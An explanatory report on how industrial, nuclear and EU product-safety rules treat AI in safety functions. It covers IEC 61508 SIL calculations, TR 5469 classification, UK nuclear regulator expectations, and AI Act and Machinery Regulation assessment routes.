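In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. American traffic law forbids this because children may be about to cross. If the road ahead is still clear, even a well-built collision-avoidance layer would have nothing to brake for.

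## Industrial, nuclear and European product rules

Chemical plants ordinarily have a separate safety layer, which is optional for car makers. One system usually runs a boiler or furnace, and another shuts it down if it becomes dangerous. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety electronics, builds on this arrangement. The car industry adapted ISO 26262 from IEC 61508.

### Protection systems under IEC 61508

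IEC 61508 calls the machine or plant the "equipment under control". A control system runs this equipment, and a safety-related system brings it to a safe state or keeps it in one. In a furnace, for example, a neural network might control the fuel supply while a conventional protection system, with its own temperature sensor, cuts off the fuel if the furnace gets too hot.

Suppose the network lets the furnace overheat once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years. The protection system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) can then be at most

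(1/5,000) ÷ (1/10) = 0.002

For a system that rarely has to act, SIL 2 covers pfds from 10⁻³ to 10⁻², and SIL 3 covers 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. The protection system therefore needs SIL 2, and the network needs no SIL. If a retrained network lets the furnace overheat once a year, the protection system needs a pfd of 0.0002, which is SIL 3, so the existing SIL 2 system is no longer good enough even though it hasn't changed.

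Under IEC 61508, designers can't claim that a control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they build it to the standard's safety requirements. They may combine control and protection in one system, but the whole system must then meet the required SIL unless they can show that its parts are independent. If the controller is a neural network, keeping control and protection separate is much easier than combining them.

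The standard also requires an independent assessment of the safety work. At SIL 1 the assessor can be another person in the same organisation, while at SIL 4 it must be a separate organisation.

### How TR 5469 classifies AI

IEC 61508 gives little help when the safety function itself contains AI. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, reprinted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), notes that mature safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. It gives an example of classifying AI on two scales. The first is the usage level, which describes what the AI does. The right-hand column applies this scale to the furnace.

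| Usage level | Role of the AI | Hypothetical furnace example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | Decides when to cut off the fuel |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make such decisions | Warns that a protection sensor is drifting |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can make decisions automatically | Helps to write the shutdown program |
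| B2 | Helps to develop a function that can't | Helps to write the sensor-warning program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Controls the fuel, and so affects how often the protection must act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and can't affect it | Forecasts fuel orders on an isolated computer |

The second scale is the technology class, which depends on how fully existing standards can cover the AI. They cover Class I completely. For Class II, engineers know how to fill the gaps with extra requirements and tests, but they don't know how to fill the gaps for Class III. One component can contain elements of different classes. The software library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

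At levels A1 to C, TR 5469 offers no adequate set of methods for Class III. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class, because the AI can't affect safety. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning in service.

One of the report's suggestions for automated decisions is to add a second, conventional safety system, with the arrangement at level C or D. The furnace network can't stop the protection system from acting, but it changes how often that system must act, which is the report's own example of level C. The level matters because a Class III network at level C would still lack an accepted method of assurance, even with a well-built protection system beside it.

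To argue for level D, engineers would have to show that the network's mistakes do not affect the safety function. They might do this by designing the protection system as if the network's outputs would constantly overheat the furnace. The network's real failure rate would then not matter, just as Wan and colleagues' guarantee holds for any network. But the protection system would have to be far more reliable than one that acts once in ten years.

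TR 5469 favours an architecture that tolerates the AI's failures over one that depends only on improving the AI. It also describes problems with supervision. Some decisions are too complex for a conventional supervisor, and if the supervisor's limits are too simple and tight, the network may behave like the limiter, which removes the reason for using a network. A human supervisor can make things worse. In the report's example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious.

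TR 5469 only gives information, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), is meant to include requirements. Part 1, which contains the requirements, became a registered project in May 2024. Part 2 will give guidance. Part 3 is a set of examples, and the comment period on a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026. None of the parts appears to have been published yet. The proposed scope on the website of BSI, the British standards body, still includes conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe.

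### The UK's two-part nuclear test

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants two kinds of evidence for a computer-based safety system. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), calls them production excellence and independent confidence-building.

Production excellence concerns how the suppliers built the system. They should follow current standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. People who took no part in specifying or designing the system should check it before installation. After installation, people who took no part in specifying, designing or manufacturing the system should devise a demonstration that it works with the plant.

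Independent confidence-building starts when the suppliers have finished. A team independent of them examines the final software, preferably with different methods. The team analyses the product, checks whether the specification was adequate and whether the suppliers followed it, and assesses their tests. This work should apply to the version the plant will use.

Independent analysis by a separate team is a third option beside sign-off and a runtime checker. A reviewer who signs off a product may rely on the developer's records, whereas ONR expects the independent team to analyse the product thoroughly itself. The team finishes before operation begins, so unlike a runtime checker, it can't intervene when a sensor fails. But it can question the specification, and so may find errors that a runtime checker built from the same specification can't detect.

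If the team finds many faults, ONR expects the operator to correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent work to show that the corrected system is safe. The team that built the sign classifier corrected its pictures and retested until the network passed, which would not satisfy the last of these expectations. Extra work to make up for a weak production process doesn't count as confidence-building unless the two use suitably different techniques.

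The independent team may run statistical tests. To show a pfd of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence, it needs about 46,000 representative tests without a failure. At three minutes a trip, testing the centreline network would take 2,300 hours, or roughly ten days on ten simulators. The team could also collect its own pictures and look for conditions in which the network fails. It would learn less from analysing the program code. It would have to repeat much of the work after each retraining.

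Without the two-part case, ONR generally accepts no claim better than about three failures in ten demands. With it, the lowest pfd an operator can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system is 10⁻⁴. ONR also warns inspectors about operators who combine many small claims. For three low-grade systems with a pfd of 0.3 each, the guide limits the combined credit in one accident sequence to about 0.1, rather than the 0.027 given by multiplying their pfds, because software faults may affect all three.

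If one of the most important functions needs several different safety systems and one of them is computer-based, ONR also wants another to work without a computer. The independent team may find a software fault before anyone relies on the software, and the non-computer system can shut down the reactor if the team missed the fault. An assessor also needs evidence like the team's findings to believe that a checker may be perfect.

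These are expectations rather than fixed rules, so an operator can depart from them if it justifies its approach and shows that the system is still safe. Strong evidence of one kind may reduce how much ONR expects of the other, but both have to be sound.

### What nuclear regulators say about AI

In September 2024, ONR, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper sets out shared principles but states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. Approval in one country doesn't bind the other two.

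The regulators sort AI by how much its failure would matter and how much autonomy it has. If AI helps design a safety system, people can check its output before using it, but there may be no time to check if AI controls a reactor. In that case, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the effects of its failure.

They generally favour the second solution. Their paper finds no existing method to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and concludes that the whole system's safety may have to come from its architecture. For instance, a conventional system could limit the AI's outputs to a safe range. But in some applications no conventional system can intervene effectively, and the consequences may be so serious that an operator would struggle to justify using AI.

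The claim about failure probability is compatible with ONR's figure of 46,000 tests, because that figure applies only if the tests represent real demands. Such tests are easier to arrange for temperatures and pressures than for camera pictures. The joint paper goes further and holds that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance.

AI can also affect safety from outside the safety system. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system analyses maintenance data for the turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop can force the reactor to shut down. The reactor's protection may work every time, but it has to act more often than its designers intended. This is the same problem as in the furnace example, and a checker that monitors only the reactor's temperature wouldn't prevent it.

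The regulators don't treat every AI failure as unacceptable, however. A robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box might occasionally make a mistake, but it also reduces workers' radiation dose, and that benefit may be much larger than the added risk.

ONR has since tested these ideas with industry. Its *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project on two uses of supervised machine learning to interpret images. The participants found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing UK regulation, but the report isn't a formal regulatory position, and the outcome would depend on the detailed designs.

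Manufacturers of nuclear parts work to high standards, so there are few real defects on which to train a network that inspects radiographs. An independent team would also have few defects on which to test it. If the network missed none of 30 representative pictures of defects, the 3/n rule would show only that its miss rate is probably below 10%.

The same report summarises research for ONR that also appeared in April 2026. The researchers found no suitable way to assure AI itself where its failure would have serious consequences. They concluded that operators could still use AI in many applications if they combined it with other technology. ONR now sees signs that a suitable architecture may make an adequate safety case possible in some of these applications.

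In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report that the US NRC expected physics-based models in roles important to safety in its 2024 assessment of gaps in its guidance, and anticipated autonomous operation in a rule it proposed in 2026 for very small reactors. They argue that nuclear guidance, among others, now requires an independent check on AI, but they are promoting their company's product, which has such a check. The joint paper sets no requirements, though it does point towards an independent check.

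### When EU law accepts the maker's own statement

EU product law relies more on outside assessors than on separate mechanisms. Before selling a product that needs a CE mark, the maker declares that the product meets the relevant laws. For some products, a notified body (an organisation designated by a national government) must first assess the product or the maker's quality system.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its main duties on "high-risk" AI. As adopted in 2024, it provides several routes.

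| Kind of high-risk AI | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most uses on the Act's own list, including safety components in road-traffic management and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply | The maker, through internal control |
| Biometric systems on that list | The maker, if it fully follows recognised European standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI that is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, for which another listed EU law requires outside assessment | The assessor under that product law |

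Aviation and road vehicles keep their own approval systems, so the centreline network wouldn't go through any of these routes.

Under internal control, the maker checks its own quality management system, its technical documents, and whether its development process matches them. A notified body that assesses AI under the Act reviews the documents and can examine the training data. If the maker's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run its own tests. It can also demand access to the trained model if other checks aren't enough. A notified body that used all these powers would come close to ONR's independent confidence-building, but it could stop much earlier if the maker's tests satisfied it.

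Neither route requires a runtime checker. The Act requires suitable robustness, which makers can achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Under the Act, people must also be able to oversee high-risk AI and intervene or stop it. If makers of a system that keeps learning describe future changes at the first assessment, those changes don't need a new assessment, as with the FDA's change plans.

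#### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, lets most makers assess their own machines. But a notified body must be involved if a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and uses machine learning to perform a safety function. The same applies to a machine that contains such a system, though the notified body then assesses only that system. Unlike makers of some other hazardous machines, the maker can't avoid this outside assessment by following recognised standards.

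Suppose a factory saw uses a camera and a neural network to stop the blade when a hand comes near. If the network counts as self-evolving, a notified body must assess it. If the network only decides how to cut the wood, and a conventional light barrier stops the blade, this rule doesn't apply to the network because it doesn't perform the safety function. The regulation therefore gives makers a reason to use a conventional checker, though it doesn't require one.

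The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers one that learned its behaviour during development and no longer changes. On a narrow reading, the maker of a saw with a fixed network might be able to assess the saw without an outside checker, even though a fixed network can misread an image just as badly as one that keeps learning.

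The regulation also requires the control systems of self-evolving machines to keep them within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct a machine at any time to keep it safe. The maker could meet the first requirement with a conventional program that blocks movements beyond a boundary, but may choose another method.

#### Dates after the Omnibus

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The package took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

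| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | January 2027 | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses on the Act's own list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products under other EU laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A maker of self-evolving safety components will need a notified body under the Machinery Regulation about 18 months before the AI Act's duties for AI in products begin.

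### A separate mechanism, a separate assessor, or both

| Rules | Separate mechanism? | Separate assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Usually, because a control system without a SIL can't supply the protection | Yes, and more independent at higher SILs |
| TR 5469 | No, but it describes how to use one | No, it only gives information |
| UK nuclear guide | Expected for the most important functions | Expected |
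| Joint nuclear paper | Favoured where failure would be serious, but not required | Not required |
| AI Act, internal control | No | No |
| AI Act, notified body | No | Yes |
| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving safety components | No | Yes |

The AI Act's internal-control route, which covers AI that protects gas and electricity supplies, is the only binding route in the table that requires neither a protection system nor an outside assessor. Other safety laws may still require the operator to add a protection system. But under the AI Act alone, the maker of such a component can be its only assessor, whereas a self-evolving safety system for a saw must be assessed by an outside body.
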